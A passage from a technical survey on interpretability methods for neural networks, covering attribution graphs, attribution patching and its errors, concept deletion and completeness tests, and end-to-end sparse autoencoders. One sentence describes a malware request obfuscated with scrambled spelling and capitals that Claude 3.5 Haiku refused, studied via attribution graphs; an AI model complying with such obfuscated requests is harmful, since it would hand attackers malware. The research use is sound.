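The formula leaves out the latent's effects through later layers, a serious omission for early latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) included some of these effects. They replaced the model's feed-forward components with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help rebuild the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they fixed the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions. They added back the reconstruction errors so that the outputs matched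 the original model's exactly.

With these parts fixed, a latent's direct influence on another latent or on a logit is its code multiplied by a constant weight. A latent can also influence the output indirectly, through a chain of other latents. The resulting attribution graph shows these connections for a single prompt.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a small model to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it correctly wrote "DAG". The graph assigned the word "National" hardly any influence. They suggest that this word mattered mainly by changing where the model attended, which the graph cannot represent.

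A graph that reproduces the output exactly may also describe the wrong mechanism, since the added error terms can make up for a poor dictionary. Without these terms, the largest transcoder for the small model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases where the original was at least 80 per cent confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the codes of selected latents to check whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. They found that it generally did, with some deviations.

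### Ablation and attribution patching

Feature ablation includes the effects of all later layers because the rest of the model runs normally. It measures the result of one particular edit exactly. It takes one run per latent, but if the baseline is zero, researchers can skip latents whose codes are already zero.

Activation patching, a related technique, replaces latent i's code uᵢ with its value uᵢ′ from a second prompt. Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The resulting change in this difference shows how much the latent contributes to the choice of verb.

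A dictionary can have so many active latents, at so many positions, that testing each one exactly is too slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with

(uᵢ′ − uᵢ) × ∂m/∂uᵢ,

where m is the output measure and the gradient comes from the first prompt. This takes two forward runs, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. For ablation, uᵢ′ is zero and the formula becomes −uᵢ × ∂m/∂uᵢ. This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, because it estimates the change that removing the latent causes.

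*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approximation for connections between components. It again scores every connection using two forward runs and one backward pass, while exact testing needs a separate run for each connection.

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly as the code moves from uᵢ to uᵢ′. If d is the resulting change in the activation and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives, the main part of the error is

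½dᵀHd.

Doubling the size of an edit therefore doubles the estimate but roughly quadruples its error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured this error for components such as attention heads, in 14 combinations of model and task. The average error for the five components with the largest true effects varied from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In one case, attribution patching estimated the effect of a GPT-2 attention head at 0.17 when the true effect was 0.77, so the head fell from 7th to 27th place in the ranking.

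The estimates were much better for single SAE latents. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small and found correlations of at least 0.9996. A single latent usually accounts for only part of an activation, so the edits were probably small enough for the linear approximation to hold. A few latents with large effects can dominate a correlation, though, so the estimates for latents with small effects may still have had large relative errors.

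Marks and colleagues also found the approximation accurate for most latents of a small language model, Pythia-70M, but it underestimated effects in the first feed-forward component and the early layers of the residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients with ten points between the two codes, which was significantly more accurate there. This adds more computation than it would for an image classifier's readout, because nodes in successive layers need separate calculations.

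Other corrections use less computation. Zhang and Wang calculated the term ½dᵀHd with one extra backward pass, which reduced the average error for SAE latents by more than 80 per cent. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured some components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error, because many errors on a prompt have the same sign. For feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to measure the largest estimates exactly. They did not test the method on SAE latents.

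Guo and colleagues tested the accuracy of the linear estimate in four combinations of model and SAE. The estimate closely matched the measured effect of small changes along a latent's concept vector. When they shifted the activation by the latent's highest observed code, the estimate still nearly always had the right sign. At five times that amount, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most latents. Gradient estimates are therefore better for judging a latent's role in normal activity than for predicting the effects of strong steering.

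Gradients also predicted the effects of ablation far better than correlations did. Among ablations that changed the output, gradient estimates had the correct sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, fitted to the relationship between the latent and the output across prompts, had the correct sign in only 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below chance because it used only the last token, so it predicted zero effect for latents that were active only earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues counted predictions of zero as wrong.

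In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An importance test based only on statistical association ranked one latent first for this kind of task, but removing it hardly changed the probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. Estimates from the gradient were close to both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches between rank and effect are.

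Attribution graphs have a further source of error, because changing one latent can switch later latents on or off, while a standard graph includes only the latents that were active before the change. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured how much this leaves out by splitting the change in the later activation into parts. In one set of SAEs, the part due to switching had a median length 1.56 times that of the whole change, which is possible because the other parts partly cancelled it. The size of the problem depends on the type of SAE, since this part was longer than the whole change in a TopK SAE but not in a ReLU SAE.

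## How importance scores are tested, and what they cannot repair

Two scoring methods can rank the same concepts differently, as the gradient and the contribution did for the St Bernard photograph. There is no list of true importances to check a ranking against, so researchers remove concepts in ranked order and record how the output changes. These tests can expose a bad ranking, but they do not test the dictionary itself.

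### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

Fel and colleagues adapted three tests from research on pixel-level explanations. One of them, concept deletion, starts with the complete code for an input. The researcher sets the code of the highest-scoring concept to zero, runs the readout on the new reconstruction and records the output. The researcher then repeats this for each remaining concept in order of importance. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area under the resulting curve is small.

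Concept insertion starts with every code at zero and restores the concepts one at a time, most important first. A good ranking now makes the output rise early, so the area is large. (The main text of the paper describes the order as increasing importance, but its proofs add the highest-scoring concept first.)

In the St Bernard example, muzzle contributed 3.0 to the logit, coat 1.2, grass 0.4 and snow 0.3. The table shows the logit that remains after each deletion under three rankings.

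| Ranking | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution: muzzle, coat, grass, snow | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| By gradient: snow, muzzle, coat, grass | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| By size of code: grass, muzzle, coat, snow | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the points joined by straight lines, the areas under the three curves are 5.35, 9.05 and 8.75. Ranking by the gradient does slightly worse than ranking by the size of the code, which ignores the readout, because the gradient ranking puts snow first for deletion.

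In this example, insertion adds no information beyond deletion. Because the readout is linear, the contributions of the removed and remaining concepts always sum to 4.9, so each point on the insertion curve is 4.9 minus the corresponding point on the deletion curve.

Whether a high deletion score is good depends on the paper. Fel and colleagues report the area under the curve, so lower is better, while Bhusal and colleagues report the area over it, so higher is better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the contribution ranking would score 0.27 by the first convention and 0.73 by the second. Subtracting one paper's figures from 1 doesn't make them comparable with the other's, because Bhusal and colleagues plot the network's accuracy, while Fel and colleagues plot its output.

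The third test, μFidelity, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The researcher picks a random set S of m concepts, adds up their scores, sets all their codes to zero and records how far the output falls. After repeating this for many sets of the same size, the researcher calculates the correlation between the two quantities:

μFidelity = corr( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , g(uVᵀ) − g(u₍S₌₀₎Vᵀ) ).

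For the six pairs of concepts in the St Bernard example, the correlation is 1 if the scores are contributions, 0.98 if they are Sobol indices and 0.14 if they are gradients. Sobol indices rank the four concepts correctly, but they exaggerate how far the largest is ahead of the others.

### Optimal scores for a linear readout

Fel and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible results on all three tests at the next-to-last layer. Any score that ranks concepts by their contributions uᵢ(vᵢ·w) is optimal for deletion and insertion. A score has a μFidelity of 1 if it equals a positive constant times the contribution, plus any constant.

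The proof for deletion and insertion uses matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics that covers problems where repeatedly taking the best available item produces the best overall set. With a linear readout, removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so the best n concepts to remove are those with the n largest contributions. The best three concepts always include the best two, so one ranking can be optimal at every step.

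RISE qualifies even though its scores are not contributions. In the St Bernard example, it scores each concept as half the sum of the full logit and the concept's contribution, which gives 3.95 for muzzle, 3.05 for coat, 2.65 for grass and 2.60 for snow. These scores rank the concepts in the same order as their contributions. The added constant doesn't affect μFidelity either, because every set contains the same number of concepts.

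Sobol indices are missing from the list because they ignore signs. Suppose the photograph also contained a tree trunk that contributed −2 to the logit. Only muzzle would have a larger Sobol index, so the trunk would be deleted second, raising the logit from −0.1 to 1.9.

For the four optimal methods, the results of these tests at the next-to-last layer follow from algebra, so running them provides no new evidence about the network. The theorems also cover only the logit of a single class and don't extend to accuracy, the measure that Bhusal and colleagues use, because accuracy depends on the other classes too. Deleting a concept that supports another class more strongly than the correct one can make a correct prediction more secure, even though it lowers the correct class's logit.

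### Why the guarantee fails in earlier layers

When the readout is nonlinear, a concept's effect can depend on which other concepts are present, and there may be no ranking that is best at every step. For example, if the readout is g = max(u₁, u₂) + 0.3u₃ and all three codes equal 1, the output is 1.3. The best single concept to delete is the third, which lowers the output to 1.0. The best two to delete are the first and second, which lower it to 0.3. A ranking that starts with the third concept cannot have the first and second as its top two, so no ranking is best for both one and two deletions.

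Occlusion scores these concepts 0, 0 and 0.3. Deleting the highest-scoring concept first leaves outputs of 1.0, 1.0 and 0. Deleting the first two concepts before the third leaves 1.3, 0.3 and 0, which gives a smaller area and so a better deletion score. The best order for insertion is the first concept, then the third, then the second. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other even when its calculations are correct.

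Fel and colleagues tested eight scoring methods on the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. On average, the results of all three tests improved towards the end of the network. This fits the theory, but the dictionaries also changed from block to block, and extraction quality also scored best at the last layer. The trend therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a more linear readout.

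Linearity can also fail inside the dictionary. Kůr and colleagues kept the linear readout of ResNet-50 but rebuilt its activations with a nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts. The sum of the occlusion scores then differed from the rebuilt class score by a root mean square of 4.46, compared with 0.09 for gradient times input. With four linear decoders, including PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder, the corresponding error was below 0.00002.

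Importance scores can add up to the output without dividing it sensibly among the concepts. For max(u₁, u₂) with codes of 1 and 0.9, gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 0, which add up to the output of 1. Yet removing the first concept lowers the output by only 0.1.

### Perfect results from an incomplete dictionary

All three tests run the readout on reconstructions. With a linear readout, the logit of the original activation is

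w·a + b = b + Σᵢ uᵢ(vᵢ·w) + w·δ,

and the scores cover only the sum in the middle. The final term, the effect of the residual, belongs to no concept.

Suppose the extraction method had failed to find muzzle. The concept vectors in the example are orthonormal, so the other codes would stay the same and the rebuilt logit would be 1.9. Deleting coat, grass and snow in that order would lower it to 0.7, 0.3 and then 0. This is the best possible deletion curve for that dictionary, and μFidelity would be 1. The tests would give perfect results for an explanation that left out 3.0 of the original logit of 4.9.

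Experiments by Kůr and colleagues show the same thing on a real network. The scores from their linear decoders added up almost exactly to the rebuilt class score, so almost all of the gap between those sums and the original score came from the residual. Importance scores can therefore move an unused concept such as grass to the bottom of the list, but they can't recover a feature that the dictionary omits.

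The tests also can't determine which directions to use. The rotated version of the grass and muzzle dictionary produces different scores from the original, yet contributions are optimal for both. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) reduces this problem by defining a concept as a subspace, which can have several dimensions. It scores the concept by multiplying w by the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. The score doesn't depend on the directions chosen within the subspace, but it still depends on how the method divides up the activation space.

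### Unrealistic activations

Setting the code for muzzle to zero gives an activation for a St Bernard with a coat but no muzzle, which perhaps no photograph would produce. In a linear readout, the remaining concepts contribute as before, but a nonlinear readout may respond to the unfamiliar combination in ways that reveal little about its normal behaviour. The measured fall in the output then reflects both the importance of muzzle and the effect of an unrealistic input.

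Using average codes instead of zeros makes the change less extreme but doesn't remove the problem, because the test would still change one of two concepts that always occur together without changing the other. Insertion may be affected more than deletion because it starts from an activation that contains no concepts.

Vielhaben and colleagues tried to avoid such inputs by removing concepts from the photograph itself. They located each concept in the image, erased its region and filled the gap with an algorithm that extends the surrounding picture. They left out the insertion version of the test because keeping those images realistic would have required much better filling. In a ResNet50 classifier, removing the concepts found by their subspace clustering method lowered accuracy more steeply than removing those found by K-means or ACE. For two methods that require orthogonal concepts, including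 PCA, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was removed.

They also point out a weakness of deletion tests in general. A method could achieve the steepest possible fall by treating the whole dog as one concept, but the explanation would then add nothing to an ordinary heat map. Another drawback is that erasing a region removes every other concept in the same place.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, recommends treating large gradient-based scores as a shortlist to check by ablation or patching. It explains that such scores are reliable only if the change in a code corresponds to a meaningful change in the original activation, and ablation may not meet that condition either.

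### Redundant and inactive concepts

Ablating one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for each other, just as occlusion missed the two signs of a dog. If g = max(u₁, u₂) and both codes equal 1, ablating either concept leaves g at 1, so each scores zero.

The Shapley value of each concept is ½ because, by definition, Shapley values must add up to the total and must be equal for interchangeable concepts.

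Two concepts that are both necessary would also receive ½ each, so researchers have to remove the concepts separately and together to tell the cases apart. There are 300 pairs to test among 25 concepts and about 34 million among 8,192 latents. Three or more latents may also be able to replace one another.

Ameisen and colleagues often observed several mechanisms contributing to the same computation in parallel. They argue that a mechanism may be worth identifying even if the output doesn't strictly need it, which makes necessity too narrow a standard.

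Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case that most scores would miss because the relevant latents are inactive. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, some latents represent being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people and things suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" latents are off. Any score that multiplies a latent's code by its slope gives them zero. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about an invented name, "Michael Batkin".

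### Completeness

A different kind of test measures how much of the model's performance the whole set of concepts can support. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call this completeness. They measure how closely an activation matches each concept vector, set weak matches to zero, and collect the results in a vector c. They then train a small neural network q to turn c back into an activation, which they pass to the original readout g. If r is the accuracy of random guessing, completeness is

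η = (max_q accuracy of g(q(c)) − r) / (accuracy of f − r).

It is 0 if the concepts do no better than chance and 1 if they support the full accuracy of the original model.

One of their examples shows why a list of individually important concepts may be insufficient. Suppose a model determines whether an odd number of m concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can only guess the answer, so the completeness of those m − 1 concepts is 0, and it rises to 1 when the last concept is included.

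Yeh and colleagues tested the measure on a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 per cent. The method that found these concepts trains the dictionary to increase completeness.

They also created images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. For each method, participants looked at examples of five extracted concepts and named the shape that each set of examples had in common. They identified all five relevant shapes with the completeness-based method, an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with K-means and 3.0 with ACE. Only eight people tested each method, but the true concepts were known, so this is direct evidence that the other methods missed some of them.

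Completeness describes a whole set, and ConceptSHAP divides it among the individual concepts. The score for concept i is its Shapley value:

sᵢ = Σ_S [(k − |S| − 1)! |S|! / k!] × [η(S with i added) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts and k is the total number of concepts. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

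For the film reviews, the four concepts had ConceptSHAP scores of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, whereas exact Shapley values would add up to 0.97, perhaps because Yeh and colleagues estimated the scores by regression. The first two concepts were both negative. Adding typical phrases for the first concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases for the second lowered it only to 0.364. The second concept still had the higher score, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that it may help to identify mildly negative reviews that the first misses. A concept's share of completeness is therefore different from the size of its effect on the output.

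Completeness can show that a dictionary has omitted something, which deletion tests can't do. It is much less useful for finding unused concepts. Adding one can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because q doesn't have to use it.

An unused concept can even have high completeness if it is correlated with the answer. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that, for one yes-or-no concept c and a model with outputs h of +1 or −1, the central term of the measure reduces to

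½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[h | c = ℓ]| × P(c = ℓ).

This is the accuracy of guessing the model's more common answer separately for inputs with and without the concept. Suppose half the photographs in a set show St Bernards, the classifier makes no mistakes, and grass appears in 80 per cent of the St Bernard pictures and 20 per cent of the others. The formula gives 0.8, so grass has a completeness of 0.6, even if removing it would never change a prediction. Training q can take a long time, according to the same paper.

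Kůr and colleagues point out that Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels, so reproducing the model's mistakes does not raise a concept set's score. They propose comparing the outputs with the original model's instead, and allowing any function of the codes as the new readout. A very flexible function could compute things that the original readout does not, but in their ResNet-50 experiments, retrained readouts reduced the original readout's error by only about 9 per cent at most.

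Vielhaben and colleagues avoid training altogether by calculating completeness from the classifier's weights. If w⊥ is the part of w that lies outside all the concepts, their score is

1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖².

Completeness measures how sensitive the logit is to each concept but ignores how strongly the concept occurs. Suppose the weights in the St Bernard example lie entirely within the four concepts. Leaving out muzzle would reduce completeness to 0.72, while leaving out snow would reduce it to 0.38, although snow contributed only 0.3 to the logit. Reconstruction error has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how strongly a concept occurs but ignores how sensitive the logit is to it.

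### Scoring the residual

Researchers can also give the residual its own score. Vielhaben and colleagues treat everything outside their concepts as one extra concept, so that all the contributions add up to the original logit, apart from the constant b. If the St Bernard dictionary lacked muzzle, the extra concept would receive the missing 3.0.

In one example, a ResNet50 classifier recognises a police van mainly by its windows and markings. The residual, scored as an extra item, covers mostly the background and is the only item that lowers the class score. However, opposing effects can cancel in its single score. If the dictionary omitted one feature that added 2 to the logit and another that subtracted 2, the residual would score zero.

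Marks and colleagues included the residuals as nodes in their language-model circuits, the networks of latents that they thought produced a behaviour. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) shows influential residuals the same way in its circuit diagrams. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also adds a residual to a circuit if the residual's importance score is high enough.

A residual node can contain many features at once, so Marks and colleagues considered it unfair to compare a circuit that includes such nodes with one made of individual neurons. They also measured how well their circuits worked without the residual nodes. In another test, they left all the residuals in place and ablated only a few nodes from the circuit. The model could then no longer match verbs with their subjects, so the residuals could not perform the task on their own.

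The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain similar error nodes, and two scores summarise how much depends on them. The completeness score (different from Yeh and colleagues' measure) is the share of inputs to influential nodes that comes from latents or words in the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

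On one example prompt, their cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores may differ so much more than the completeness scores because losses accumulate along a path, and paths tend to be longer with separate transcoders. If each step preserved 78 per cent of the influence, four steps would preserve only 37 per cent.

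The error nodes make the replacement model's output match the original model's exactly, but the match doesn't hold when activations are altered. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably in later layers.

Error nodes also have no incoming connections, so researchers can't trace what produced them. In one case, someone sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with scrambled spelling and capital letters in the prompt, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed latents related to refusal at the start of the reply, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated them.

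## Training the dictionary to preserve the model's output

Importance scores cannot recover a feature that the dictionary omits. Researchers can make such omissions less likely by training the dictionary with a loss that rises when a reconstruction changes the model's prediction.

### Task-driven dictionary learning

The idea is older than concept-based explanation. In *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010) trained dictionaries on data vectors x, not network activations, for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. For a given dictionary V, the code u*(x, V) best balances the reconstruction of x against a sparsity penalty. A linear predictor with weights W then predicts the label y from the code.

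Earlier researchers usually learned the dictionary first and fitted W afterwards. Mairal and colleagues learned the two together by minimising

E[ℓ(y, W, u*(x, V))] + (ν/2)‖W‖²,

where ℓ is the prediction loss and the last term keeps the weights small. Reconstruction still determines the code for each input, but the dictionary itself changes only to improve the predictions. The codes are awkward to optimise through, because their slope changes abruptly whenever an entry reaches zero. Mairal and colleagues showed that the average over inputs is nevertheless smooth under mild assumptions, so stochastic gradient descent works.

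They noted that classification does not always need perfect reconstruction, as long as the codes capture the features that separate the classes. They also proposed a mixed objective that weights the prediction loss by 1 − μ and the reconstruction loss by μ, and can use unlabelled data.

Explaining an existing network requires two changes to this scheme. The training target must be the network's own output, even when it is wrong, rather than the true label. The readout g must also stay fixed, because a newly trained predictor could use information in the codes that the network does not use.

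### Adding the classifier's predictions to NMF

FACE, the method by Bhusal and colleagues, makes both changes for image classifiers. It looks for non-negative U and V that minimise

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ p̂),

where p and p̂ are the class probabilities computed from the original and rebuilt activations, and λ is a weight that the researcher chooses. With λ = 0 this is ordinary NMF.

The standard NMF algorithm multiplies the entries of U and V by non-negative factors, which doesn't work with the KL term. FACE instead uses projected gradient descent. At each step, it moves U and V a short distance down the gradient of the loss, then sets any negative entries to zero. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the loss keeps falling if the steps are small enough, but the algorithm may settle at a solution that isn't the best. Their argument covers plain gradient steps, but their implementation uses the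 optimiser Adam, which rescales each step. For 1,500 images of one class, the optimisation took only about 26 seconds on a single graphics card.

They justify the KL term with Pinsker's inequality,

‖p − p̂‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(p ‖ p̂)),

where the left side adds up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. When the probability of "St Bernard" fell from 90 to 80 per cent in the earlier example, these changes added up to 0.2. The KL divergence was 0.037, so the inequality gives a limit of 0.27.

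The inequality holds for any two probability distributions. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE's average KL divergence of 0.220 limits the average total change to 0.66, and CRAFT's 0.240 limits it to 0.69. The inequality doesn't show how low the KL divergence will get in training. It also applies to the reconstruction as a whole, so it guarantees nothing about any single concept.

Bhusal and colleagues also argue that a low KL divergence makes the softmax behave almost linearly around the rebuilt activation, so that changes to the codes have predictable effects. This doesn't follow, because a low KL divergence means that two outputs are close but doesn't show how sharply the output curves when someone edits a code.

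The table compares FACE with CRAFT, using 25 concepts per class. Deletion is the area over the accuracy curve and insertion is the area under it, so higher is better for both.

| Dataset and network | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE | Insertion, CRAFT | Insertion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.752 | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.646 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
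| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.691 | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.971 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.571 | 0.905 | 0.764 | 0.974 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.604 | 0.635 | 0.953 | 0.971 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.592 | 0.649 | 0.960 | 0.978 |

FACE did better on every measure. Its advantage in KL divergence was small for ResNet-34 on ImageNet and large for MobileNetV2. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the difference in deletion scores was no larger than the variation between runs.

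The deletion scores reflect the quality of the reconstruction as well as the ranking of the concepts. For the class "Train", ResNet-34 had only 40 per cent accuracy on CRAFT's reconstructions before any concepts were deleted, so deleting them could lower accuracy by less than it could with FACE.

### How much the KL term contributes

Other results from Bhusal and colleagues make it doubtful that the KL term accounts for all of this improvement. They varied λ on ImageNet with ResNet-34 and recorded the average KL divergence:

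| λ | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.466 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 |

A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is far too small to influence the solution, so 0.302 is presumably what the same algorithm would reach without a KL term. Larger weights increased the KL divergence. At the true minimum of the objective, giving a term more weight never increases it, so the algorithm must have stopped at poor solutions when λ was large. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching a whole distribution over many classes is hard. With weights above about 10³, the deletion and insertion scores fell sharply on ImageNet and COCO, and the accuracy of the reconstructions also fell on ImageNet.

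The starting values of the optimisation had a large effect on FACE's results. For the ImageNet class "Golf", replacing random starting values with values based on a singular value decomposition of the activations reduced the KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92.

FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six settings. CRAFT minimises only reconstruction error, so the second term in FACE's objective can't explain this result. Differences in initialisation or optimisation probably contributed.

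Some evidence favours the KL term. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced it with the squared difference between the logits, the KL divergence rose from 0.220 to 0.315, so the term has some influence. On CelebA, where the classifier has only four classes, the deletion and insertion scores kept improving until λ reached about 10⁵. A comparison with λ = 0 from the same starting point would separate the effect of the KL term from that of the initialisation.

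Bhusal and colleagues did not run a human study, so we also don't know whether people can understand the new concepts. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE ranked the fur on the body first. For the class "Gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the classifier does not rely on the features people expect. That may be right, but the KL term could make the concepts less readable, and readability was one of the main reasons for choosing NMF over PCA.

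### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Braun, Taylor and colleagues had brought the idea to language models a year earlier, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They were concerned about feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. In the extreme case, an SAE could have a separate latent for every input and reconstruct the activations very well without revealing anything about how the model computes its output.

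They inserted an SAE at layer l of a frozen language model and compared three training losses:

- Local: ‖a − â‖² + φ‖u‖₁
- End-to-end: KL + φ‖u‖₁
- End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL + φ‖u‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σₖ ‖a⁽ᵏ⁾ − â⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here â is the reconstructed activation, ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the codes, and KL is the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the SAE. The last sum compares the original activations a⁽ᵏ⁾ at each layer k after the SAE with the activations â⁽ᵏ⁾ that the model computes from the reconstruction. L is the number of layers, and φ and β are weights. Neither end-to-end loss compares a with â directly.

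The table shows three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE. When Braun and colleagues instead compared SAEs with equal numbers of active latents, the increase in the model's loss with either end-to-end version was less than 45 per cent of the increase with the local one. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data hardly improved the local SAEs. This is good evidence that local SAEs use many of their latents to represent properties of the activations that matter little to the output.

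Braun and colleagues found one such property at layer 10. They mapped the latents of a local SAE and a downstream SAE in two dimensions by the similarity of their concept vectors. One region contained 593 local latents and only 2 downstream ones. The latents there pointed away from the first principal component, which mainly separates the first token of a text from the rest.

The correlation between the component's original values and the downstream SAE's reconstruction was 0.996 at the first token but only 0.262 at later tokens. To check whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component at later tokens with its value from other texts. The KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any other direction among the first 30 principal components. At those positions, the direction with the highest variance was therefore the least important of the 30, which shows that ranking directions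 by variance can differ from ranking them by variance times sensitivity.

The downstream SAE also seemed to split features less. In one group of latents, the local SAE had separate ones for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "goes by" and "step-by-step", while the downstream SAE had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. The downstream latents were at least as easy for a language model to explain as the local ones.

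The main drawback is that training takes more computation, because every step has to run the rest of the model and calculate gradients through it. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. At layer 6, for example, it took about 11 hours instead of 5.

### Matching the output by a different route

A reconstruction can preserve the model's output while changing the features that produce it. Suppose the next layer has one unit that responds to muzzles and another that responds to collars, and the score for "dog" is the sum of their activations. A photograph that activates the muzzle unit at 3 and the collar unit at 0 scores 3. If the dictionary's reconstruction activates the muzzle unit at 0 and the collar unit at 3, the score is still 3 and the KL divergence is zero. An explanation based on the reconstruction would then attribute the prediction to a collar that isn't in the picture.

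Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and their results suggest the problem is real. The end-to-end SAE matched the model's output about as well as the local SAE in the table, but the activations it produced at every later layer were much further from the originals. Its latents also differed considerably between two random seeds, which suggests that many different dictionaries can produce nearly the same output.

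Part of the difference comes from scale. At layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average 31 per cent as long as the original activations, compared with 92 per cent for the local SAE. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each component reads it, which can hide the change in length. But later components add their outputs to the shortened activations, so those outputs can make up a larger share of the total. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end reconstructions were much more accurate, but still less accurate than the local SAE's.

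The downstream terms are their reply to the objection. In the dog example, the squared error between the next layer's activations, (3, 0) and (0, 3), is 18, so training would penalize the false reconstruction. In GPT-2, the downstream SAE's errors at later layers were very close to those of the local SAE, and its latents were consistent across the two seeds. It still needed about half as many active latents as the local SAE.

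Squared errors at later layers, however, give weight to high-variance directions whether or not the output depends on them, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may bring back less important features. Similar activations at later layers also make it less likely that the model reaches its output by a different route, but they don't rule it out. A method such as FACE, which works at the next-to-last layer, has no later activations to compare, so only its reconstruction term can discourage false matches.

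### Shorter and cheaper training

End-to-end training has practical disadvantages beyond the time each step takes. Researchers normally compute a large set of activations once, shuffle them and use them to train several SAEs. They can also stop the model at the layer they are studying. They can do neither when the loss depends on the output. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimated that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training.

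Karvonen proposed training SAEs on reconstruction error as usual and bringing in the output only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this final stage is

½(‖a − â‖² + α KL),

where α is the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. This keeps the two terms the same size, although their original sizes differed by a factor of between 50 and 1,000.

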